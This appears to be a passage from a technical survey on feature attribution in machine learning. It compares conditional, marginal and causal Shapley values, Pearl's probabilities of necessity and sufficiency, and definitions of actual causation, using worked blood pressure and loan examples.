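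Suppose a model has two features, a patient's blood pressure $x_1$ and weight $x_2$, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.8. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores weight. For a patient at (1, 1), it predicts 1. The average prediction is 0, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

Once blood pressure is known, the prediction is 1 under every rule. The rules can therefore disagree only about $v(\{2\})$, the expected prediction for somebody whose weight is known and whose blood pressure isn't. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can come gives

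$$\phi_1 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}v(\{2\}), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}v(\{2\})$$

Under the marginal rule, $v(\{2\})$ is 0, the average blood pressure in the population. Under the conditional rule, it is 0.8, the average among people of this weight. Under the interventional rule, it depends on why weight and blood pressure are correlated. If weight raises blood pressure, setting weight to 1 raises expected blood pressure to 0.8. If blood pressure affects weight, or diet affects both, setting somebody's weight leaves their expected blood pressure at 0.

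| Why the features are correlated | Marginal $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight affects blood pressure | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Blood pressure affects weight | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| A common cause affects both | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |

### Should a feature that the model ignores get credit?

The conditional rule always gives weight a credit of 0.4, even though the model doesn't use it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this also happens with real data. They fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the fitting procedure dropped seven of the ten features. Conditional Shapley values still gave credit to those seven. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a mortality model that doesn't use body mass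 index. Conditional values still gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with features the model does use, such as arm circumference. In a fairness audit, this could lead someone to conclude that a model uses race when it doesn't.

Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't violate the sensitivity axiom, under which a feature that adds nothing gets zero, because the axiom is about $v$, not $f$. Under the conditional rule, learning a patient's weight moves the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8, so weight adds something to $v$. The axiom therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature missing from $f$ will get zero.

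Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for the marginal rule. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered in the model. A patient's real weight may be connected with their blood pressure, but typing in a different weight doesn't change the blood pressure entry. Finding what causes the model's output therefore means intervening on some entries and leaving the others with their usual distribution. This gives the marginal value function, which can be computed without any knowledge of causes outside the computer. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal expectations were the right choice, and that later attempts to estimate the conditional version more accurately were a mistake.

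They support this with experiments on simulated data and smartphone sensor data, in which marginal values came closer than conditional ones to the true attributions of linear models. But they defined a feature's true attribution as its coefficient times the distance of its value from the feature's average, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional values are from marginal ones, and can't show which is right.

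Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a patient who shares no measurement with any other patient in the data. Whichever feature comes first in the order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same amount. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data caused this. Analysts can average over similar patients instead of identical ones, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients must be.

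Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing features from a single comparison case. A refused loan applicant could choose a comparison case of their own age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things they can change. Often, though, there is no compelling choice of comparison case. Averaging the results over comparison cases drawn from the population gives the marginal values again.

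Defenders of conditional values reply that the marginal rule depends on how the model treats impossible cases. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give a census example in which the rule can combine "never married" with "husband". *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent. In the blood pressure example, the marginal rule sometimes combines the patient's weight of 1 with a blood pressure of −2. People of that weight have an average blood pressure of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so −2 is more than four standard deviations below average. This is harmless for $f = x_1$. But a neural network trained without such patients could predict almost anything for them, and those predictions would affect the attributions.

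Suppose, in a more extreme version of the example, that blood pressure and weight were perfectly correlated. Then the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ would make the same prediction for every real patient. The marginal values are (1, 0) for $f$ and (0, 1) for $g$, while the conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for both. The two models still need different explanations if the correlation might break. If a new drug lowers blood pressure without changing weight, the predictions of $f$ will fall and those of $g$ won't, and only the marginal values reflect this difference.

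Watson thinks that none of the three rules is better in general, and that each is "the right answer to a different question". The marginal rule describes how the model responds to its inputs, which is what an auditor often wants to know. The interventional rule describes how the prediction would respond to changes in the world, which matters for planning. The conditional rule can be read as measuring how much information a feature gives us about the prediction.

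Frye and colleagues provide good evidence that conditional values can answer this last question. They trained a classifier to detect seizures from one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps. They then added the steps in chronological order and used the conditional rule to calculate how much accuracy each one contributed. The contributions fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. They also trained a separate classifier on each initial stretch of the recording, and the accuracies closely matched the running totals of the contributions. Unlike the experiments of Janzing and colleagues, this test compares the attributions with independent measurements.

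Conditional values can mislead people who read them as effects. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) explains a mortality prediction for a 40-year-old by comparing the patient with a 35-year-old. The marginal value for age was 0.1, but the conditional value was −0.26, as though being older protected the patient. The patient's low magnesium level had suggested somebody older than 40, so learning the true age lowered the expected risk. The conditional value makes sense as a measure of what age added to the other evidence, but it doesn't measure the effect of ageing.

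Watson recommends conditional values for explanations of the world when the causal relationships are unknown. That seems risky if anyone will act on the explanation. If diet causes both high weight and high blood pressure, the conditional rule assigns a credit of 0.4 to weight, even though losing weight without changing diet would leave the prediction unchanged.

The conditional and interventional distributions agree when a known feature causes an unknown one and the two have no other connection. For example, if the only connection between weight and blood pressure is that weight raises blood pressure, we should expect a blood pressure of 0.8 whether we observe a weight of 1 or set it to 1. The distributions differ when an unknown feature causes a known one, or when something else causes both. Watson also states that they differ whenever a known feature causes an unknown one, but the weight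 example shows that this is wrong.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the interventional value function. A feature can then get credit for its influence on other features as well as for what the model does with it directly, and they separate the two. Suppose the analyst has set the features in $S$, is about to set feature $j$, and leaves the features in $R$ unknown:

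$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_j, X_R) \mid do(x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_j, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_j, X_R) \mid do(x_S, x_j)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_j, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]$$

For the direct effect, the analyst changes only the model's entry for $j$ and keeps the distribution of the unknown features fixed. For the indirect effect, the unknown features respond to the change. The two effects add up to $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$, and averaging each over all orderings splits the Shapley value into a direct part and an indirect part. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects. If weight raises blood pressure, weight's credit of 0.4 is entirely indirect and blood pressure's 0.6 is entirely direct.

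The loan example shows the same thing with a model that uses both features. The refused applicant scored 17 points below average. Debts account for 4 of those points. Income and savings account for the other 13, and savings depend on income.

| Value function | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −10 | −3 |
| Conditional | −11.75 | −1.25 |
| Interventional | −13 | 0 |

Under the interventional rule, −10 of income's −13 is a direct effect and −3 is an indirect effect through savings. The conditional rule gives savings some of the blame because low savings are evidence of low income, but the interventional rule gives savings none because taking away somebody's savings wouldn't reduce their earnings. The counterfactual method of Lee and colleagues also gave −13 for income and 0 for savings. The two methods give the same result here because every relationship in the example is linear.

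Calculating interventional distributions normally requires a full causal graph, which analysts rarely have. Heskes and colleagues only ask the analyst to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and say whether the features in each group are correlated because they share a cause or because they influence one another. The algorithm then goes through the groups in order and draws values for the missing features given the values in earlier groups. It also takes into account the known values in the same group, but only if the features in that group influence one another.

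The older rules are therefore special cases. An analyst who puts all the features in one group will get the marginal values by attributing their dependence to a common cause, or the conditional values by assuming that they all influence one another. So anyone who reads either set of values as effects in the world is making a causal assumption, and often an implausible one.

Heskes and colleagues tested the method on a model trained to predict bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They ordered the features with the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. They compared two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 degrees, 10 October and 3 December, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. That temperature is low for October but high for December. The marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. The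 causal values divided the credit between season and temperature, so the explanations for the two days differed.

Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation more natural because people compare an event with what would be normal in the circumstances. This dataset has no correct attribution to check that judgement against, and they say user studies are still necessary. Someone debugging the model could reasonably prefer the marginal explanation, which shows that the model relies on temperature and responds to it similarly on both days.

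### Other ways to use a causal graph

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced, change the orderings instead of the value function. The ordinary formula gives every ordering the same weight. Theirs allows any weights $w(\pi)$ that add up to one:

$$\phi_j^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } j) - v(\text{features before } j)\bigr]$$

An analyst who knows that one feature causes another can exclude every ordering that puts the effect before the cause. If weight raises blood pressure, only the order with weight first remains. Frye and colleagues use the conditional value function, so weight gets 0.8 and blood pressure gets 0.2. These values satisfy all the Shapley axioms except symmetry. The method needs very little causal knowledge, since knowing one cause is enough to rule out some orderings.

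Frye and colleagues applied asymmetric Shapley values to a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. Sex accounted for about 3% of the model's accuracy.

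Frye and colleagues also used the opposite order to test for discrimination. In one simulated university, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In another, men also benefited from referrals that didn't appear in the data. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were non-zero in both cases. When they put department before gender, gender's value was essentially zero for the first university and clearly non-zero for the second. The test relies on their judgement that choice of department is a fair reason for the difference in admission rates. If the university had steered women towards the competitive department, the test would not have detected it.

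Heskes and colleagues raise two objections. One is that asymmetric values with the conditional rule can't handle a common cause. If diet affects both weight and blood pressure, either can come first in the ordering, and weight gets a credit of 0.4 for an effect it doesn't have.

The other objection is that asymmetric values can jump when nothing real has changed. For example, a model might output 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a quarter. If an analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and a half for the second, while symmetric causal values stay the same. Heskes and colleagues still think asymmetric values may be preferable when there is a clear order in time, since people tend to blame the root cause of a chain of events.

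Shapley Flow gives credit to the arrows of the graph, so it doesn't have to choose between root causes and immediate ones. All variables start at the values of a comparison case. The algorithm follows a path of arrows from a root cause to the prediction, updating each variable on the way, and credits any change in the prediction to every arrow on that path. It does the same for the other paths, then averages each arrow's credit over the possible orders.

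In the blood pressure example, suppose that weight affects blood pressure and the comparison case is (0, 0). Weight accounts for 0.8 of the patient's blood pressure and other causes for 0.2, so the arrows from them to blood pressure get 0.8 and 0.2. The arrow from blood pressure to the prediction gets 1, and the arrow directly from weight to the prediction gets 0. The credits on the arrows into the prediction match the marginal values, and those on the arrows out of the root causes match the asymmetric values. Wang and colleagues argue that the two sides of the older dispute were drawing the boundary of "the model" in different places on the same graph.

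Shapley Flow was tested on linear models, where the direct and indirect effects are easy to calculate. On data from a national nutrition survey, it had no error for either effect. Marginal values had no error for direct effects and a mean error of 0.8 for indirect effects, while asymmetric values had mean errors of 1.5 for direct effects and 0.6 for indirect effects. These other methods give each feature only one number, which can't match both effects when they differ, so the comparison shows what they leave out, not that they are inaccurate at their own task.

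Shapley Flow's drawback is that it requires a complete graph. Wang and colleagues drew the graph for the survey themselves and call it an oversimplification. They leave for future research whether the method can work with a partial graph.

The do-Shapley values of Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, are about a different outcome. Their value function is

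$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

where $Y$ is what happens in the world, not what a model predicts. In Jung and colleagues' example, a loyal customer of a video streaming service is expected to leave, and the company wants to know how much its discounts, sales calls and advertising each contributed.

The formula is otherwise the same as for causal Shapley values, but the results can be very different. If a model uses fever to predict an infection, raising the recorded temperature changes the prediction, so fever gets credit in a causal Shapley explanation of the model. But warming somebody up doesn't give them an infection, so fever's do-Shapley value is zero.

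*cc-Shapley* (2026) demonstrates a subtler case with a "suppressor", a feature that helps a model only by removing noise from another feature. Suppose a disease and a recent meal both raise a blood marker. A good model will subtract the effect of the meal, so it will predict less disease in people who have just eaten. In a simulation with this kind of structure, *cc-Shapley* found that causal Shapley values gave the suppressor a negative value, and it calls this false. The negative value is true as a claim about the model but false as a claim about the disease, since eating doesn't prevent it.

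*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) presents a version of the method that requires the analyst to know the graph but not the equations. It allows unmeasured common causes, as long as the available data still determine the effect of setting each combination of features.

### What if the causal graph is wrong?

Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and they advise having a domain expert verify it first. The blood pressure example illustrates how much a wrong graph can matter. All three explanations of the correlation fit the same data, but weight's causal Shapley value is 0.4 under the first and 0 under the other two. Its asymmetric value could be 0.8, 0 or 0.4, depending on the explanation. By comparison, misjudging the correlation as 0.7 instead of 0.8 would change the causal value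 only from 0.4 to 0.35. More patient records would improve the estimate of the correlation, but they wouldn't show which way the arrow points.

Learning the graph from data doesn't always solve the problem, because causal discovery often recovers only a set of possible graphs. For example, if two features are independent once a third is known, the third may cause both, or it may lie between them on a causal chain that runs in either direction. Li, Tran and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* that a single effect can have several estimated values when more than one graph is possible.

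Li and colleagues respond by measuring only direct effects on the prediction, which they define as the result of changing one feature while holding all the others fixed. In the blood pressure example, weight would have no effect under any of the three graphs. That makes the explanation robust, but it again explains only the model, and a patient can't use it to find out whether losing weight would lower their predicted risk.

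Another option is to keep the indirect effects and report the uncertainty. An analyst who isn't sure why weight and blood pressure are correlated could say that weight's causal Shapley value is either 0 or 0.4. An analyst who thinks there is a 50% chance that weight affects blood pressure could also report the average, 0.2, because Shapley values are linear in the value function. But 0.2 isn't the right value under any of the graphs, so the two values are probably more useful to somebody deciding whether to diet.

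In a talk on causal Shapley values, Bucur (2025), one of the method's inventors, recommends using a partial causal graph or estimates of causal strength whenever they are available. Bucur cites Causal SHAP, a method by Ng and colleagues that reweights Shapley values by estimated causal strengths. The estimates come from IDA, a procedure that computes the possible effects under the graphs compatible with the data. This reduces the need for an expert to draw the graph, but the strengths may still differ between compatible graphs.

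Recent work has made more progress on reducing the computation these values require. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and in principle each requires its own interventional estimate. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that many subsets must have the same value. If $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and only $X_3$ affects the outcome, then once $X_3$ is set, setting the other two makes no difference. Likewise, once $X_2$ is set, setting $X_1$ makes no difference. The seven non-empty subsets therefore have only three distinct values.

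The paper's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of distinct cases, which ranges from $d$ to $2^d$ for $d$ features, depending on the graph. If it evaluates only some of the cases, its estimates can be several orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods as the number evaluated approaches the total. The paper also proves that if an analyst can work out the effect of setting each feature on its own from the data, they can work out all the do-Shapley values too. For 20 features, the analyst then has to check 20 effects instead of about a million. But if the analyst has drawn an arrow from weight to blood pressure when diet causes both, a faster or more exact calculation will still give weight credit for an effect it doesn't have.

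## When is a feature necessary or sufficient for a prediction?

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to anyone who has a low income or has defaulted on an earlier loan. Tom has both problems. Each is sufficient for a refusal and neither is necessary, because the model would refuse him for either one alone. If he fixes only one, the model will refuse him again.

Shapley values don't show whether a feature is necessary or sufficient. When Tom is compared with somebody who has neither problem, whichever of his problems comes first in the order accounts for the whole refusal, so each gets a Shapley value of one half. At a more lenient bank that refuses only people with both problems, the same comparison again gives each problem one half, because whichever comes second accounts for the whole refusal. But Tom could get approved by the lenient bank by fixing either problem, while at his own bank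 he would have to fix both.

### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Judea Pearl proposed measuring necessity and sufficiency separately. Let $x$ mean that a possible cause is present and $y$ that the outcome occurs, with $x'$ and $y'$ for their absence. Let $y_x$ mean that the outcome would occur if somebody made the cause present. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) reviews three of Pearl's quantities:

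- Probability of necessity, $\mathrm{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$: of the cases with both the cause and the outcome, the share that would not have had the outcome without the cause.
- Probability of sufficiency, $\mathrm{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y')$: of the cases with neither, the share that would have had the outcome if the cause had been present.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency, $\mathrm{PNS} = P(y_x, y'_{x'})$: of all cases, the share that would have the outcome with the cause and not without it.

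Suppose 100 people apply to the strict bank. For each of them, an analyst can change one entry, leave the other alone and run the model again.

| Income | Past default | Applicants | Decision | Decision if only income changes | Decision if only default changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 10 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low | No | 20 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Adequate | Yes | 10 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
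| Adequate | No | 60 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

Of the 30 applicants with low incomes, 20 would get a loan if their income were adequate, so low income has a probability of necessity of 67%. All 60 accepted applicants would be refused if their income were low, so low income has a probability of sufficiency of 100%. The decision depends on income for these 80 of the 100 applicants, so the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 80%. For a past default, the three probabilities are 50%, 100% and 70%.

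The 67% is an average over people in different situations. Among the ten applicants who, like Tom, have both problems, the probability of necessity is 0% for each problem alone and 100% for the two together.

### What data can and can't settle

These figures are exact because they only concern the model, and the analyst can simply run it on the changed entries.

In the world, a low income can also cause a default. To know whether the 30 applicants with low incomes would have got loans with adequate ones, we would need to know which of them would then have had a default on their record. The table doesn't show this, because nobody observed these people with adequate incomes. Anywhere from none to all of them might have had clean records, so the probability of necessity could be anything from 0% to 100%. The PNS must be at least 60%, because 60 people with adequate incomes got loans and would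 certainly have been refused with low incomes. It can't be more than 90%, because the other ten people with adequate incomes were refused.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, derived the tightest possible bounds for an analyst who doesn't know how the outcome comes about. With nothing but records of who had the cause and who had the outcome, the bounds are

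$$0 \le \mathrm{PNS} \le P(x,y) + P(x',y')$$

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains the upper bound. The cause can only make the difference for people who have both the cause and the outcome, or neither. In the table, these groups are 30% and 60% of applicants, which again add up to 90%. The lower bound is 0% instead of 60% because the formula doesn't use the bank's rule that a low income always means refusal.

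Experiments help, but they may still leave a range. Suppose the bank once gave a random half of its customers an overdraft. Years later it refuses loans to 50% of those who got one and 30% of those who didn't. The overdraft may have led some people into default and saved others from it. *Causality in the Can* (2024) gives the bounds that combine experiments with ordinary records. Let $p_1$ be the share of people who would have the outcome if everybody had the cause, $p_0$ the share if nobody had it, and $p$ the share who have the outcome in the records. Let $m$ be the upper bound from records alone, given above. Then

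$$\max\{0,\; p_1-p_0,\; p-p_0,\; p_1-p\} \;\le\; \mathrm{PNS} \;\le\; \min\{p_1,\; 1-p_0,\; m,\; p_1-p_0+1-m\}$$

For the overdraft, with refusal as the outcome, $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_0 = 0.3$, $p = 0.4$ and $m = 0.6$, so the bounds run from 20% to 50%. Experimental results would be the same at both ends. At the lower end, the overdraft causes 20% of customers to be refused a loan and causes nobody to be approved. At the upper end, it causes 50% to be refused and another 30% to be approved.

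*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* explains that such bounds come from a linear program. The program finds the smallest and largest PNS across every mixture of customers whom the overdraft would harm, help or leave unaffected, as long as the mixture fits the data. Partial knowledge of the causal graph rules out more mixtures and narrows the range. Tian and Pearl also show that assumptions can reduce the range to a single number. One such assumption is monotonicity, which means that a cause never works in the opposite direction. For example, if the overdraft never helps anybody get a loan, the PNS is 20%.

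### Finding the smallest sufficient sets

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, introduced a method called LENS that looks for sets of conditions instead of scoring features one at a time. The user supplies four things:

- The model $f$, with a yes-or-no output.
- A context, which is the distribution of cases $z$ over which to calculate probabilities.
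- A list of factors, which are conditions such as "income is low" or "income is low and there is a past default". For each case, $c(z) = 1$ if factor $c$ holds.
- An ordering of the factors by preference, for example with shorter ones first.

A factor's sufficiency for the prediction $y$ is $P(f(z)=y \mid c(z)=1)$, the share of cases with the factor that get the prediction. Its necessity is $P(c(z)=1 \mid f(z)=y)$, the share of cases with the prediction that have the factor. LENS goes through the factors in order of preference and keeps each one whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, but skips any factor if the user prefers one it has already kept. It then reports how many of the cases with this prediction have at least one of the kept factors.

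With the 100 applicants as the context and a threshold of 90%, LENS would return two explanations of Tom's refusal, "low income" and "past default". It would leave out the combination because each factor is sufficient on its own. Low income covers 75% of refusals and past default covers 50%, and between them they cover every refusal. At the lenient bank, LENS would return only "low income and past default". LENS therefore distinguishes the two banks, which Shapley values couldn't do.

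The 75% differs from Pearl's 67% because it measures how many refusals involve a low income, while Pearl's figure measures how many an adequate income would have prevented. In this framework, Pearl's probability of necessity is the degree to which the absence of the cause is sufficient for the opposite outcome.

Watson and colleagues prove that several other methods measure sufficiency. For a yes-or-no prediction, the value function behind Shapley values measures the sufficiency of holding some features at their actual values. Anchors, which looks for a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same, measures sufficiency under the name "precision". A counterfactual explanation is the factor that changes the input least while being sufficient for the opposite prediction. LENS can also reproduce Pearl's probabilities, but only if the context already contains the right counterfactual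 cases. If the data leave those cases uncertain, as they do for Tom's default, LENS doesn't remove the uncertainty.

One experiment compared SHAP's most important features with LENS's best set of the same size, for 50 applicants in a German credit dataset and 25 emails in a spam dataset. LENS's sets had higher sufficiency at every size from one to nine. This is unsurprising, since LENS searches for sufficiency and SHAP doesn't, but it means that a list of top features may not be sufficient for the prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also found that many common post-hoc methods don't reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

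The comparison with Anchors is fairer, because both methods aim for the same threshold. On 100 credit applicants with a threshold of 90%, Anchors missed the threshold for 14% and LENS for none. Watson and colleagues also tested a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. They replaced words with the neutral word "plate" and found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive label, and that changing any one of them would have made it negative. Each of the three words was therefore necessary, like each of the two problems at the lenient bank.

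In a second review, "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", either "choose" or "even" was enough for a negative prediction when a placeholder replaced every other word. But in the full sentence, replacing either of them made the prediction positive, although the other was still there. A word that is sufficient on its own may therefore not be sufficient when other words are present.

LENS's main limitation is that it has to consider every subset of features. Watson and colleagues reply that people can't take in long explanations anyway, and recommend describing the data in fewer, more meaningful parts. They reduced each email to ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line, which makes 1,023 non-empty subsets. Limiting the length of explanations would also help, since with 20 features, only 1,350 of the roughly one million subsets contain one to three features.

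### Scores from a causal diagram

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) applies Pearl's probabilities to system-level explanations. Its system, LEWIS, estimates how likely a decision would have been to change if one attribute had been different. For instance, a refused applicant would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture, and an approved applicant would have had a 53% chance of refusal with a worse credit history.

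To bound the scores, LEWIS needs a causal diagram, past data and an ordering of each attribute's values from worse to better, but it doesn't need the equations. It can calculate the scores exactly if improving an attribute never turns an approval into a refusal and the data include enough variables to remove confounding.

LEWIS's labels can be confusing. For refused applicants, it reports how sufficient a better value of an attribute would be for approval. If income and default don't affect each other, this score for income at the strict bank is 67%, which is also the necessity of low income for refusal. Galhotra and colleagues also define the scores for sets of attributes, which can show that attributes matter together even when their individual scores are zero. For Tom, income and default each score zero, but the pair scores 100%.

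On simulated loan data with known correct scores, LEWIS produced estimates close to those scores. It also captured the indirect effects of age and sex on the decision, through savings and the state of the applicant's current account. SHAP, which describes only the model, gave age and sex scores near zero. When up to 25% of the relevant cases broke the monotonicity assumption, LEWIS's estimates stayed within 5% of the correct scores.

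LEWIS ran quickly on an income dataset with 48,000 rows and 14 attributes, taking 7.5 seconds to explain the model as a whole and 4.2 seconds to explain an individual case. The evidence from real datasets is weaker because, for these datasets, Galhotra and colleagues could only check whether the explanations agreed with intuition and earlier research.

They also call non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency "incorrect and misleading", but Watson and colleagues disagree. The criticism seems fair only if someone uses LENS with a purely observational context to predict the effects of an action.

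### Which fact caused the refusal?

The theory of actual causation concerns single events, such as Tom's refusal, rather than averages over groups. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, neither of Tom's problems caused his refusal, because removing just one would not have changed the outcome.

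Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more flexible definition. In the version from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: $X = x$ and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There is a set of other variables $W$, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have happened if somebody had changed $X$ while holding $W$ at its actual values.
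- AC3: No smaller part of $X = x$ meets the first two conditions.

Changing Tom's income alone doesn't prevent the refusal, whatever else we hold at its actual value, but changing both his income and his default does. The actual cause is therefore the combination "low income and past default", and each fact is part of that cause. Halpern gives the same analysis of a forest fire when lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start it. Earlier versions of the definition allowed $W$ to take values it didn't actually have. We could then suppose that Tom had never defaulted, and because his income would have made the difference in that case, it would count as a cause by itself. At the lenient bank, all versions count each fact as a separate cause.

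Which feature caused the refusal also depends on how the bank reaches its decision. Suppose it checks income first and looks at credit history only if the income is adequate. Tom then never fails a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and give him an adequate income, he gets the loan, so his low income is the cause of the refusal. His default isn't part of the cause, because the bank never looked at it. Yet a bank that checks both at once would make the same decision about every applicant. Querying the model's inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two banks, so an analyst needs to know the intermediate steps.

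Even then, the causes can depend on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose the strict bank checks both facts at once and records whether it refused someone for income only, default only or both. If we add these three reasons to the causal model, we can hold "income only" and "default only" at their actual value, "no". Changing either of Tom's problems then removes the remaining reason, "both", so each problem becomes a cause on its own. Halpern considers this a strength of the definition, since including those variables suggests that we care how the outcome came about. But it also means that two analysts can agree about every decision and still disagree about its causes. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and aims to show that this one is useful.

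An explanation can be shorter than a cause. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) require an explanation to guarantee the outcome in every situation under consideration. Wherever the explanation and the outcome both hold, some part of the explanation must also be part of an actual cause. "Low income" meets this standard, although it is only part of the cause of Tom's refusal. Chockler and Halpern criticise an earlier adaptation by Mothilal and colleagues, which requires the explanation to contain a complete actual cause and so would accept only "low income and past default". In an election with three voters where one vote is enough to win, the only explanation it would accept for a victory is that all three voted for the candidate.

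The situations to consider depend on what the person receiving the explanation already knows. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about a man with lung cancer who had worked with asbestos for years. Someone who already knew about the asbestos wouldn't accept it as an explanation for the cancer.

### Explanations as guides to action

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that explanations should guide action, and that they must therefore state what people have to leave alone for the advice to work. In one example, a bank grants a loan if

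$$\text{Income} + 5 \times \text{Savings} > 225{,}000, \qquad \text{Savings} = 0.3 \times \text{Income} + \text{Deposit}$$

An applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies for a loan. If the bank tells the applicant that this income and deposit are sufficient, they may think they can spend 20,000 of their savings. If they did, the bank would refuse the loan.

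Beckers distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency to avoid such misunderstandings:

- Weak sufficiency: setting $X = x$ guarantees the outcome if nobody interferes with anything else.
- Direct sufficiency: setting $X = x$ guarantees the outcome whatever anybody does to the other variables.
- Strong sufficiency along $N$: setting $X = x$ guarantees the outcome as long as nobody interferes with the variables in $N$, which carry the effect of $X$.

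The income and deposit are weakly sufficient, and they are strongly sufficient along savings. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient. Beckers defines a sufficient explanation as a pair $(X = x, N)$ where $X = x$ is strongly sufficient along $N$. A good sufficient explanation has nothing superfluous in either $X = x$ or $N$.

A counterfactual explanation combines two sufficient explanations. $X = x$ must be sufficient for the actual outcome and $X = x'$ for a different one, both along the same $N$ and with some other facts $W$ held at their actual values. Suppose an applicant has an income of 75,000, a deposit of 2,500 and therefore savings of 25,000. An income just above 85,000 would get the applicant the loan, provided the deposit stays the same and the applicant lets the savings grow with income.

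Tom's low income and his default are each a sufficient explanation of his refusal, but only the two together give a good counterfactual explanation. Beckers defines actual causes as something between these two kinds of explanation. $X = x$ rather than $x'$ is an actual cause if it belongs to a good sufficient explanation that would not remain at least as good with $x'$ in its place. "Low income" guarantees Tom's refusal and "adequate income" doesn't, so his low income is an actual cause, and so is his default. Halpern instead counts each as only part of a cause.

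Knowing an actual cause can help even if removing it wouldn't change the outcome. Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 250,000 and large savings. The income alone guarantees the loan, but the applicant would get it without that income too. If they move to a job that pays 200,000, they can no longer be sure of approval if they spend all their savings.

The definition also avoids some bad advice. Suppose a fire breaks out in an office and sets off the sprinklers, which save the building. The fire is sufficient for the building's survival as long as the sprinklers work, but lighting a fire is a bad way to protect a building. The fire isn't an actual cause on Beckers's definition, because the absence of a fire would have guaranteed survival whether or not the sprinklers worked.

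Beckers also applies the definition to discrimination. In one example, Billy rejects religious job applicants and Cindy rejects those who aren't religious, so nobody gets hired. A but-for test would find no discrimination, since changing an applicant's religion never changes the result. On Beckers's definition, religion is an actual cause of every rejection. That seems right, and auditors therefore have good reason not to rely on but-for tests alone.

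All of this assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model. If the features don't affect one another, the three kinds of sufficiency become equivalent, and every part of a good sufficient explanation is an actual cause. Beckers treats this as a warning about how much the usual independence assumption hides. But someone who is only asking about the model can use the simplest definition. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) takes that approach, treating a model's inputs as causes that have no causes of their own.

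### Applying actual causation to larger models

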